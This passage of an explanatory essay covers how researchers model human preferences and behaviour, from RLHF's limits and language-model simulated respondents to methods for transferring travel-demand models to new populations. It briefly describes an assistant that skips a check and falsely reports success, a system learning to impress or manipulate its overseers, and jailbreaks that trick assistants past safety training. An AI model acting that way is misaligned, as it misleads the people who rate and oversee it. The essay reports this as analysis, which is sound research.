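When β is 5, this is 2.5, so even the best method may deliver only 40% of the possible benefit. The comparisons don't contain enough information about how strongly people feel, and collecting more of them from new raters doesn't help. When β is large, the worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice as bad as the best method's. It becomes far worse, and in some conditions unlimited, when training must also keep the assistant close to its original behaviour, as developers usually require.

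An alternative, Nash Learning from Human Feedback, achieves the lowest worst case that Gölz and colleagues prove possible. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. But it still only counts votes, and in the first example, where nobody makes errors, it would also choose A. These figures are all worst cases, and none measures how strongly real raters disagree.

*Capturing Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) argues that a single reward function for everybody is unlikely to suit language models, because people disagree so much about what the models should write. It analyses reward functions that can adapt to individual users, and shows that their accuracy depends on the number of raters as well as the number of comparisons. A company with a million comparisons from ten people may know those ten people's preferences very well, but it has only ten examples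 of how people differ.

Raters may also disagree because they have different beliefs about the assistant. Shaheen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dandekar and co-authors which found that people's comparisons depend on what they think the AI can do. Two raters who want the same thing could therefore give opposite ratings, and an adaptive reward function given only their votes would represent the disagreement as a difference in taste.

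Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a more modest remedy. Their method estimates a range of possible scores for each answer rather than one, and a wide range is a sign that something hidden is affecting the ratings. They tried it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and it detected the conflict without information about which standard each rater had used. When they penalised answers with a wide range of scores, the reward model became much less likely to favour answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick an assistant into ignoring its safety training. The method can warn a company that raters disagree about the Pell Grant, but the company still has to decide whose view should count.

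### Modelling people better

One response is to build better models of people. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that such models should be personal, take account of context, and change over time. Each of these requirements adds variables, so fitting the model takes more data on each person.

Researchers have had some success inferring people's beliefs from their actions. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) starts with tasks in which the goal is already known, and looks for the beliefs about the world that would make a person's actions sensible. In a computer game, it found that people played as if the game were slower than it was. Correcting for this meant the program could help players crash less often, and in a related test, the method inferred accurate rewards from misguided behaviour. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann,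 because the known goals supply information that behaviour alone lacks. The method assumes that people have the same false beliefs when they pursue other goals.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies the idea to people who evaluate an AI. Suppose an assistant skips a difficult check and reports that everything is fine. A rater who believes the report will give it a high rating, and a program that treats the rating as approval of what the assistant did will infer that people like skipped checks. A program that also models what the rater believed can infer that the rating was for the check the rater thought had been done, not for the report. Lang and Forré find that some ambiguity can remain even then.

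Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether researchers can get people to express their preferences in the way the program's model assumes, rather than changing the model to match people. This could work well for paid raters, who can be trained. It would be less useful for learning from the public, who have had no such training, and a company that relied on trained raters would again be fitting its model to an unusual group.

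### Doing without preferences

A more radical response is to stop assuming that people have a reward function. Steinhardt notes that a consumer's preferences may not fit any utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people judge their own values. If people's answers depend on how they are asked, there may be no fixed reward function for a program to infer.

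A designer who takes this view could train a system to do what people do, without inferring why. One example is a language model that answers as a particular person would. But imitation copies mistakes too, so a system that imitated Alice would leave every paper until the last day. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that researchers infer rewards because they want systems that can do better than people, or work in situations where nobody has shown them what to do.

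### Modelling people less

*Thoughts on Human Models*, by the AI researchers Kumar and Garrabrant, suggests that some powerful AI systems should not model people at all. It gives the example of an AI that designs public transport for a new city. When the designers test the AI on made-up cities, its plans look good and come with persuasive arguments. If the system has no model of people, a plan that looks good probably is good. If it has a detailed model of what people approve of, the plan may look good because the system has learned what impresses them. Approval therefore becomes a weaker test as the system learns more about the people who check its work.

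They also worry that a programming error, such as a reversed sign, would be much worse in a system that had an accurate description of what people value, because the system might then pursue the opposite of those values. A system that can predict people's mistakes is also better able to manipulate them. More speculatively, a very detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

Kumar and Garrabrant also give the case against their own proposal. People find it hard to describe everything they want, and a system that can't learn the rest from them may do exactly what they asked with terrible results. Some tasks can't be separated from people, and they admit that public transport is one of them, since people have to use it. Systems with good models of people may also work better. They conclude that designers should decide early whether to model people, and should model them either very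 well or not at all.

The evidence in this section suggests that "very well" is a demanding standard. The transport system can take a middle course, though, by modelling only some human behaviour. To compare two bus routes, it needs a model of how travellers respond to times and fares, which designers can check by counting passengers. It does not need a model of which arguments persuade the city council. The logit model at the start of the section on students covered travellers' responses but not persuasion. A language model trained on human writing has probably learned a good deal about both, and its designers have no simple way to remove one and keep the other.

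## Can language models stand in for people?

A planner could describe a commuter in ordinary words and ask a language model whether this person would take the bus. Researchers and companies increasingly use language models in this way, as *simulated respondents*, in opinion polls, market research and experiments. Developers train these models on a vast amount of human writing, which covers nursery runs, bad knees and crowded buses as well as fares and timetables. But the planner still chooses variables when she decides what to put in the description, and the answer also depends on how the model fills in whatever she leaves out.

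### Three ways to simulate a person

The simplest method is a *demographic prompt*. The researcher tells the model to answer as, say, a 35-year-old woman who lives in a city and earns $50,000 a year.

A richer prompt contains a real person's interview transcript or survey answers, and the model predicts how that person would answer a new question.

Researchers can also *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on records of what people chose. This changes the model's parameters, whereas a prompt changes only its instructions.

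### What the prompt leaves out

Suppose the woman lives in the invented city, and the planner's prompt gives her age, her income, and the times and prices of the bus and the car, but doesn't mention children. The right answer for someone like her is 35%, the average of 60% for commuters without a child to drop off and 11% for those with one. If the language model in effect treats every such commuter as childless, it will give 60%, and the planner can't see this assumption in the answer. With a logit model, the planner could read the list of variables and see that children were missing.

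*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) showed that the details a model fills in can also change with the question. Suppose the planner asks about a $2 bus and then about a $5 bus. For city commuters, the extra $3 lowers the value of the bus by 0.6, which should reduce the share of childless commuters who take it from 60% to 45%. But the model may associate a $5 fare with a more comfortable bus. If the added comfort is worth 0.6, the simulated share stays at 60%, and the planner concludes that fares don't matter. Real commuters already know how comfortable their bus is, and a new price in a questionnaire doesn't change that.

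Gui and Toubia compared simulated demand with a real experiment on 40 products and found that this kind of confounding can produce implausible results. The planner could hold the bus's comfort fixed by describing it in the prompt, but Gui and Toubia warn that the model then gives artificial weight to whatever the prompt mentions. They recommend telling the model how the experiment works, for example that the researcher picked the fare at random.

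### Do interviews make better copies than demographics?

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built a simulated copy of each of 1,052 American adults. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a model from 2026. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each participant about their life and opinions. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The researchers removed from each prompt the questions they wanted the model to predict.

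| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Giving everyone the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic prompt | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

A demographic prompt was barely better than giving everybody the same answer. Adding the interview and survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between the same-answer rule and the participants' own consistency.

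Earlier results can look better than they are because researchers divided a model's accuracy by how consistently participants repeated their own answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) lists scores from earlier work of 0.83 for copies based on interviews and 0.74 for copies based on demographics. On the new data, giving everyone the most common answer would score 0.75 (an accuracy of 59.3 divided by a consistency of 79.5), even though this method ignores how people differ.

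Much of the improvement comes from the extra facts about each person, and a researcher doesn't need a language model to use them. Park and colleagues also trained decision trees on the participants' demographics and survey answers, and these got 72.6% right. The trees had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same question they had to predict. The language model didn't have those answers, so a researcher could use it for a question nobody had asked before. When the researchers trained a smaller language model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other people's answers, it got 75.2% right with the interviews and 62.2% with only demographics.

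The interviews did not help with behaviour in games played for real money, such as the Dictator Game. The average error was 0.27 with a demographic prompt and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own second attempts. The simulated people also stayed closer than the participants to the choice that earns the most money, which is how the economist's ideal person would behave. These results should worry a planner, because choosing a bus is more like choosing in a game than like stating an opinion about religion.

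An older comparison, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), found less benefit from detailed records. Copies based on a person's full record had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for copies based on demographics and 0.734 for copies given no information about the person. But the full record did markedly better on another measure. One possible reason the studies differ is that a person's opinions predict their other opinions well but are less useful for predicting how they will respond to an unfamiliar task.

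### Centaur

The best-known model fine-tuned on behaviour is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text. The experiments include more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Centaur was trained to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far in the experiment.

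The researchers tested Centaur on participants it had not seen, and then on experiments that differed more and more from those in the training data. The first kept the structure of a task from the training data but replaced its story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. The second was a game of repeated choices between three options with uncertain rewards. The third tested logical reasoning, which they had deliberately kept out of the training data.

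The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to what people actually chose, calculated from the published scores.

| | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

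Centaur did better in every row. The three-option test was closer to Centaur's training data than it may seem, because Psych-101 includes similar games with two options and with more than three. The specialised models were also at a disadvantage, because psychologists normally fit such models to each participant separately, and here the models had to predict people they had never seen.

### The critics

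Several groups suspected that Centaur predicts choices without using the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu) found that Centaur could beat specialised models even with the task removed and only the participant's earlier choices left. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order to always choose the option labelled J. Centaur should then have predicted J on every trial, but it still predicted the participants' real choices better than the specialised models did. Its predictions were worse than with the original instructions, so it was making some use of them.

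Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, also pointed out that a model can be good at predicting a person's next choice and still behave nothing like a person when it makes all the choices itself. Suppose a commuter drives for 50 days and then takes the bus for 50 days. The rule "same as yesterday" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 days, but a simulated commuter who starts by driving and follows this rule will never switch to the bus.

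Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a game in which the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through. People switch after a few trials. Centaur switched only weakly on average, and in some runs it never switched. Llama without Centaur's fine-tuning predicted individual choices less well, but its switching was closer to people's. In a second game, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had run the same game and reported that Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points compared with 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two teams used different measures, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but matching people's average reward is a weak test of whether a model behaves like them.

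Jeffery Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from a person's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even a perfect imitation would not explain how people think, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

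Binz accepted part of this. He told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet provide a new theory of the mind, but could serve as a benchmark for theories. His team had already tried this with an experiment where people chose between products rated by experts. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple theory did not, and used them to improve the theory until it fitted as well as Centaur.

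### Retests of the Centaur method

The strongest reply to the shortcut criticism came from outside the original team, in Oh and Gobet's *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026). They trained 14 new models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the text from 27 experiments. On a scale where 1 means that a model predicts as well as it did with the full text and 0 means that it does no better than chance, the models scored 0.84 without the instructions. The score fell to −0.12 when the researchers also replaced the details of what participants saw and were told with vague phrases such as "a shape". So the models make little use of the instructions, as Liu and Ding had found, but they depend heavily on the content of the experiment.

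Oh and Gobet also found that language models trained on behavioural data predict new people well but new situations less well, and that more data of the same kind will not remove this limit. The random forests that valued lotteries showed the same pattern. On new participants in familiar experiments, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters could match one with 70 billion, and extra participants helped less and less. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, the language models differed much more, and only three of the 14 beat the best model without behavioural training.

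Most people who simulate respondents use ordinary AI assistants rather than models like Centaur. To make an assistant, developers first train a *base model* to predict the next word in human writing, then give it further training, called *post-training*, to make it helpful and accurate. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared base and post-trained models on a new collection of experiments with 208,021 participants. Across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, post-training almost always made a model worse at predicting what people did. The effect was small but growing. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

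One likely reason is that post-training rewards correct answers, and people often give wrong ones. In the same study, adding facts such as a participant's age, gender, nationality and education to the prompt changed the accuracy of individual predictions by no more than 0.02 standard deviations. Including a variable in the prompt therefore doesn't ensure that the model uses it correctly.

The 2026 paper also retested Centaur on experiments outside its training data and found an average improvement of 0.28 standard deviations. This supports the claim that Centaur can generalise to new tasks. It does not address the objection from Namazova and colleagues, because the test again measured how well the model predicted people's choices, not how it behaves when it generates choices on its own.

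### Do simulated groups vary as much as real ones?

Language models tend to give answers that are too similar to each other. This is a problem even for a planner who may not need to simulate each person accurately, as long as the simulated city as a whole resembles the real one. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests for models of behaviour, found that general-purpose models underestimate how much people differ, while models trained on behavioural data often do worse at predicting individuals.

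Too little variation also makes experimental effects look too large. Researchers usually report an effect as

d = difference between group averages / standard deviation within groups

Suppose a leaflet raises people's willingness to try the bus by 1 point on a ten-point scale. If the standard deviation among real people is 2 points, d is 0.5. If the simulated people have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the same 1-point difference gives a d of 2.

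*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model called Chiron, trained partly to correct this. Individual answers from experiments are rarely public, so the researchers made up respondents whose answers matched the published averages and standard deviations, and trained the model on them. They then compared it with leading general-purpose models on 25 effects from studies it had not been trained on. The average error in estimating d was 0.22 for Chiron and between 1.25 and 3.90 for the other models. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.8 large, so the other models' errors make their simulated experiments useless for judging how much a leaflet would help. Chiron also predicted individuals better, with an average accuracy of 50% across 29 kinds of behaviour, compared with 39% to 42% for the other models.

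A simulated group can match the average and spread of a real group's answers to every question, yet be made up of people who combine those answers in ways no real person does. Suppose a survey has 100 yes-or-no questions, and half the people in a city answer yes to all of them while the other half answer no to all of them. A program that tosses a coin for each simulated person's answer to each question will match the city's average and spread on every question. But a typical simulated person will say yes about 50 times, while everyone in the city says yes either 100 times or not at all.

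Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, designed a measure to detect this. For each real respondent, they found the most similar simulated one and measured how much the two sets of answers differed. They then compared these distances with the distances between real respondents:

coverage gap = distance to the nearest simulated person / distance to the nearest other real person

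Both distances are at the 95th percentile, so the measure reflects the people the simulation represents worst. A gap of 1 means the simulated people cover the population as well as another sample of real people would. The researchers gave six language models demographic prompts based on two 100-question surveys of Americans.

| | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
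| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Each question answered independently, with the right shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Simple statistical model of which answers go together | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six models did worse than a method equivalent to tossing a suitably weighted coin for each question. The comparison favours the statistical methods, because they were fitted to the same people they were meant to resemble. A planner could not do this for a city she had not surveyed. The six models were mostly small. More capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, sometimes came close to the coin-tossing method or beat it, but none beat the statistical model that took account of which answers tend to occur together.

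The longer prompts used by Park and colleagues reduced several of these faults but did not remove them. Compared with a demographic prompt, a prompt that combined interviews and survey answers closed 57% of the gap in variation between simulated and real people, and 60% of the gap in how strongly different answers were correlated.

### Which populations do they match?

Most of this evidence comes from Americans, so it does little to address the worry that psychology relies on WEIRD people. Ye and colleagues cite research showing that language models only weakly capture differences between countries.

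*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a test outside America. It compares a language model small enough to run on a laptop with a conventional statistical model based on demographics. Each model predicted the direction in which a group's opinions would differ from the average, a task where guessing would be right half the time. The language model was right in 84% of cases and the statistical model in 77%.

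The gains were smaller for the exact shares. On questions left out of the training data but taken from the same families of surveys, the language model would have had to move 4.5% of its answers to match the real ones, compared with 5.1% for the statistical model and 5.6% for the national figures. On new questions, it would have had to move 4.7%, more than two larger commercial models (3.7% and 3.3%). Training on particular surveys again seems to have helped most with similar questions.

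### Decision models

An ordinary language model writes out an answer, while a *decision model* takes a description and a list of options and returns a probability for each, as a logit model does. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compares ten of these new models with eight language models from families including GPT, Claude and Gemini. Its main results concern the four decision models that score highest on general tests: Jev, D1 Ultra, Mammoth and Perplexity.

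The researchers began with a survey that asks American households what they would do if their earnings rose or fell by 10%. They described 1,000 of the households to each language model by age, sex, race, state, education, marriage, employment and income. They measured the mismatch between simulated and real answers on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Treating all seven possible answers as equally likely scored 0.66. Most of the language models did worse, scoring between 1.22 and 2.47. All four leading decision models did better than both the equal-odds guess and every language model.

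The second test used five economic games, including the Dictator Game and the Ultimatum Game. The leading decision models matched the spread of human choices better than the language models in 79 of 80 comparisons, and the other comparison showed no significant difference. But the language models were better at picking typical answers. Several even looked more typical than people do, which a model can easily achieve by giving the same common answer every time. Suppose 50% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. A model that always chooses A gives a more common answer than a randomly chosen person 50% of the time. A second randomly chosen person does so only 31% of the time.

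The third test is the most useful for a planner because it involves real decisions and prices. In an earlier field experiment, Mas and Pallais asked applicants for call-centre work to choose between two jobs that differed in pay and working arrangements. For example, one might pay $19 an hour for fixed hours in an office, and the other $16.50 with the option to work from home. As the pay gap widened, applicants moved gradually from one job to the other. The leading decision models reproduced this gradual shift, but the language models tended to switch abruptly. Averaged over five working arrangements, the best decision model was a distance of 1.14 from the human curve, and the best language model was 1.55.

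If a planner simulated a fare cut using a model that switches abruptly between choices, the model would predict almost no new passengers until the fare fell to some threshold, and then a sudden jump. In real data, passenger numbers rise gradually because people's circumstances differ, such as whether they have a child to drop off.

None of the models reproduced human carelessness. Between 25% and 30% of the real applicants seemed to choose at random, so the researchers removed this noise from the human data before the comparison. As with choices13k, a planner has to decide whether to predict what people prefer or what they will write on the form.

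The results may also overstate how well all the models perform, because the human data came out before the developers trained them, and the training text may have included the findings. The household survey and the job experiment covered only the United States. Saxena and colleagues cite a study by Asseri and Asseri, which found that Jev defaults to American values. The main practical advantage of the leading decision models is speed. They were roughly ten times faster than the fastest language model, so researchers could simulate much larger populations.

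### A test on travel choices

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Decision Modeling*, tested their method, ATHENA, on records of 500 travellers in Switzerland choosing between the train, the car and the Swissmetro, a proposed underground railway. ATHENA first has a language model suggest formulas for the value of each option to people of a given age, gender and income. It keeps the formulas that fit best, then writes a description of each traveller's preferences and revises it using that traveller's recorded choices.

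The last column is again the typical probability the model gave to the option people chose, calculated from the published scores. A model that gave each of the three options equal probability would score 33%.

| | Choices predicted correctly | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Logit model | 61% | 43% |
| Random forest | 71% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a plain prompt | 63% | 7% |
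| GPT-4o-mini with ATHENA | 81% | 34% |

ATHENA was clearly the best at predicting each traveller's choice, but its probabilities were hardly better than giving each option a one-in-three chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these cautious probabilities reflect the uncertainty of human decisions, but the logit model also allows for uncertainty, and its probabilities were more accurate. A planner who adds up probabilities to forecast passenger numbers might be safer using the logit model.

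These results come from single runs of 2024 and early 2025 language models, so a current model might do much better. Even with a newer model, ATHENA would need records of each traveller's own choices to adapt to that traveller. The planner has such records for her students but not for the rest of the city.

### Simulated customers in tests of AI agents

Developers also use simulated people to test AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. In a widely used test called τ-bench, a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase, and the agent has to help while following the company's rules. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent succeeds if the company's database ends up in the correct state and the customer has received all the necessary information.

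The score is meant to describe the agent, but it also depends on how the customer behaves. An agent that often forgets to ask for an order number can still succeed in 90% of the tests if 90% of simulated customers mention the number unprompted. If only 30% of real customers do, the agent will fail most of them.

*UserProxyBench* (2026) gives an example of this fault, in which a simulated customer volunteers a phone number before the agent asks for it. The task was supposed to test whether the agent would collect the number. Such errors can be hard to find because the most common failure of simulated customers has almost no visible effect on the agent's score.

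*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with real people, kept the agent, tasks and scoring the same, and found that the two groups behaved differently. *Lost in Simulation*, which also used τ-bench, concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for human ones. *UserProxyBench* cites evidence that an assistant's measured performance can change when a different model plays the customer. A developer comparing two agents should therefore at least test both with the same simulated customers and check some of the results with real people.

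Some developers now use simulated customers to train agents as well as to test them. These agents learn from customers who may offer their phone numbers without being asked, but they are meant to serve everyone who contacts the company.

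## What can be done when a model must be used on people it was not fitted to?

A planner who could afford to survey the whole city would do that instead of using the student model. Most planners can't, but statisticians have developed several methods that need less data. These methods differ mainly in what the planner must know about the new population.

### Reweighting

If an experiment included too few parents, the planner can count the ones it did include more heavily. Pearl and Bareinboim give the formula for this in *External Validity* (2014):

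P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

The asterisk marks the target population. Here y is taking the bus, x is the fare, and z is whether a person has a child to drop off. The expression do(x) means that somebody sets the fare, as in an experiment, rather than recording it. The planner uses the experiment to find what share of each group rides at the new fare, then averages these shares, weighting each group by its proportion of the target population.

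Suppose she tries the $1 fare cut on university staff, who mind each dollar as much as other city commuters do, and 10% of whom have a child to drop off. With the cut, 64.6% of those without a child take the bus and 13.0% of those with one, which makes 59.4% of all staff. Half of the city's commuters have a child to drop off, so the forecast for the city is

0.5 × 64.6% + 0.5 × 13.0% = 38.8%

This is correct, and the only new fact she needed was the share of parents in the city.

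The formula assumes that people with the same z respond the same way in both populations. If she had experimented on students, and 10% of them had been parents, reweighting would have given 63%, because students also care more about money. z would also have to include whatever explains that difference, such as income.

Like the earlier correction for hidden subgroups, reweighting requires *overlap*, which means that every group in the target population must also appear in the training population. If no parents take part in the experiment, there is no estimate for half of the city. A very small overlap is not much better. If only ten of the 1,000 staff are parents, the estimate for that half comes from ten people, and the forecast is about as precise as a survey of 80 people picked at random from the city.

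Reweighting by the wrong variable can also create an error. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York. The treatment's effect depends on age, but the researchers recorded only language skill, which tends to rise with age. If New Yorkers are just as old but learn languages younger, the Los Angeles result needs no correction, and reweighting by skill would treat New Yorkers as older than they are. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs correcting. The recorded data could look the same in both cases, so the researchers have to know why language skill differs between the two cities.

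The weights must also change if the policy affects z. For example, some people may sell their cars if bus fares fall. A planner who reweights by car ownership would then need to know how many people will own cars after the fare cut, which is harder than finding out how many own them now.

### Updating a model with a small local sample

Reweighting uses no information about how people in the city travel. If the planner can interview even a few hundred of them, she can use their answers to update the parameters. *Guide for Travel Model Transfer* (Rossi and Bhat, 2014) describes the methods that travel modellers use.

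The simplest is to adjust the constants, which made the forecast of a fare cut worse in the invented city. *Transfer scaling* also multiplies all the other parameters by a single number:

V_new = new constant + scale × (old time and cost terms)

This helps if city people are less responsive to everything. But it leaves the ratio of time to cost unchanged, so the estimated value of an hour would still be $6 in a city where the true value is $12.

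*Bayesian updating* averages the old and new estimates of each parameter, giving more weight to the more precise one. The weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error. Suppose the student survey puts the cost parameter at −0.40 with a standard error of 0.02, and a small city survey puts it at −0.20 with a standard error of 0.10. The weights are 2,500 and 100, and the updated parameter is

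(2,500 × −0.40 + 100 × −0.20) / 2,600 = −0.39

The city survey has hardly any influence, because the student survey is very precise about the wrong people.

*Combined transfer* deals with this by adding the square of the gap between the two estimates to the old estimate's squared standard error. The gap is 0.20, so the old estimate's weight falls to 1 / (0.0004 + 0.04), or about 25, and the updated parameter is −0.24. But a small sample can produce a large gap by chance. If the true figure for the city were −0.40 after all, combined transfer would have made the model worse.

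*Joint estimation* fits one model to the student and city records together. The planner can let the cost parameter differ between the two groups and keep the same time parameter for both, which is the right choice in the invented city. She can also add a variable for children and estimate its effect from the city records alone. Bayesian updating doesn't allow adding a variable, because both models must contain the same ones. But joint estimation requires the original survey records, which the owner of a borrowed model may not share.

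*Evaluation of transfer methods for spatial travel demand models* (Karasmaa, 2007) compared ways of transferring models from Helsinki to Turku, using local samples of six sizes. According to Rossi and Bhat, the tests included predicting how travel would change if driving alone cost 10% more or public transport took 30% longer. Joint estimation gave the best predictions in almost all cases. Transfer scaling and Bayesian updating did poorly, and the results of combined transfer depended heavily on the size of the local sample.

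With enough local data, the old model may not be worth keeping. *Criteria for selecting model updating methods for better temporal transferability* (Sanko, 2020) describes two earlier studies that each used an old survey of a city and samples of newer records. The samples ranged from 400 to 4,575 records in Helsinki and from 400 to 32,328 in Toronto. In Helsinki, a model fitted only to the newer records predicted about as well as combined transfer and better than the other three methods, even with 400 records. The Toronto results were the same, except that joint estimation did best when the model left out personal characteristics and there were no more than 800 newer records.

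Sanko points out that both studies tested their models on data from the same year as the new records, and that each drew its small samples only once. To avoid these problems, Sanko used commuting surveys of Nagoya from 1971, 1981 and 1991, drew repeated samples of 100 to 10,000 records, and tested the resulting models on data from 2001. Sanko advises using only the recent records if there are many of them, and otherwise using transfer scaling or joint estimation. Sanko gives no general cut-off because the numbers depend on the city and the model.

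These surveys covered one city at different times. A survey of students is probably a worse guide to a city than an old survey of the same city, so there should be even more reason to rely on a few hundred local interviews instead. In the invented city, 400 interviews would include about 200 parents.

Local examples also help language models. In *Graph RAG as Human Choice Model* (2025), a language model simulated how people in Cambridge travel, with 50 real examples from San Francisco for reference. The San Francisco examples improved its predictions, but less than examples from Cambridge did.

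A planner with no local data can only borrow a model unchanged and choose its source carefully. Rossi and Bhat found some evidence that models transfer better between similar areas, but they found no study that had defined "similar" rigorously.

### Partial pooling

In combined transfer, a planner must use the gap between just two populations to guess how much populations differ in general. A planner with data on many populations can estimate that variation properly.

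Suppose she has surveyed many districts of a city, some of them thoroughly and others hardly at all. She could treat each district separately, but then a district with ten respondents would get a very unreliable estimate. She could also give every district the city's average, which would ignore real differences. A *hierarchical model* does something in between, called *partial pooling*. It assumes that the districts' true bus shares are scattered around a common average, and estimates the amount of scatter from the data. The estimate for each district is then

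w × district's own share + (1 − w) × common average

where w = variance between districts / (variance between districts + sampling variance of the district's own share).

In this example, the common average is 35% and the true shares have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| District | People surveyed | Share taking the bus in the survey | w | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 50% | 0.94 | 49% |
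| East | 10 | 60% | 0.29 | 42% |
| Campus | 10 | 80% | 0.38 | 52% |
| West | 0 | none | 0 | 35% |

North has enough data that its estimate depends almost entirely on its own results, while East's estimate comes mostly from the other districts' data. West has no data, so its estimate is the common average, and the model also gives a measure of how far off this could be. If the scatter is bell-shaped, the true share in West is probably between 15% and 55%.

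Partial pooling can fail when a district really is unusual. If 83% of the campus's residents take the bus, the ten interviews that gave 80% were nearly right, and pooling moved the estimate 28 points in the wrong direction. The model treated the campus as an ordinary district whose sample happened to include many bus riders. The planner could fix this by adding the share of students as a variable, so that the model pulls each district towards the average for districts like it. She again has to know which variable matters, and she needs a fair number of districts, since two or three would give little information about how much districts vary.

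### Correcting predictions with real answers

The planner may also have a model, such as a language model, that can predict anyone's answer cheaply but not very accurately. *Prediction-powered inference* combines many of these predictions with a smaller number of real answers. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applies it to large American surveys.

The method needs a survey of the target population and a much larger file, such as a census, that records the same personal characteristics but not the answer of interest. The model predicts an answer for everyone in both. The estimate is then

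average prediction in the large file + average of (real answer − prediction) in the survey

The second term measures how wrong the model is and corrects for it.

Suppose a model predicts that 70% of the city's commuters without a child to drop off take the bus, and 30% of those with one. Both figures are too high, since the true ones are 60% and 11%. The large file shows that half the commuters have a child, so the average prediction is 50%. The planner's survey of 400 people happens to include too many without a child, 220 instead of 200, and 38% of the whole sample take the bus. For these 400 people the model predicts 52%, so it is 14 points too high, and the estimate is

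50% − 14% = 36%

The true share is 35.4%. The survey alone gave 38% and the model alone gave 50%. The correction removed the model's bias, and the large file offset most of the survey's sampling error.

The method saves interviews only if the predictions vary with people's real answers. A model that gave everybody the same prediction would simply return the survey's 38%. For a well-calibrated model, the survey becomes as precise as one with

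n / (1 − R²)

respondents, where n is the real number and R² measures how well the model predicts individuals, from 0 (no better than guessing the average) to 1 (perfect). An R² of 0.10 adds 11% to the effective size of the survey, and an R² of 0.40 adds 67%. In the example, the 400 interviews are worth about 535.

Real gains are usually smaller. Wei and Zhu tested 83 questions on health and opinions, using a census file of more than three million people. Machine-learning models trained on earlier rounds of the same surveys increased the effective sample size by an average of 12% for health and 7.5% for opinions. For the opinion survey, which had 3,544 respondents, that is equivalent to about 265 extra interviews. The best of the language models tested added less than 3%, but these models, such as GPT-5-mini, were much less capable than the best now available.

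Language models were more useful for new questions, which have no earlier answers to train on. GPT-5-mini predicted how people rated their own health about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 people's answers.

Prediction-powered inference can correct any bias in the model, but only if the survey and the large file represent the same population, so it does not help a planner who has surveyed only students. If she measured the model's error on students without children, she would find that 83% take the bus but the model predicts 70%. Adding those 13 points to the city's average prediction would move it from 50% to 63%, which is further from the truth.

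### How many interviews is a language model worth?

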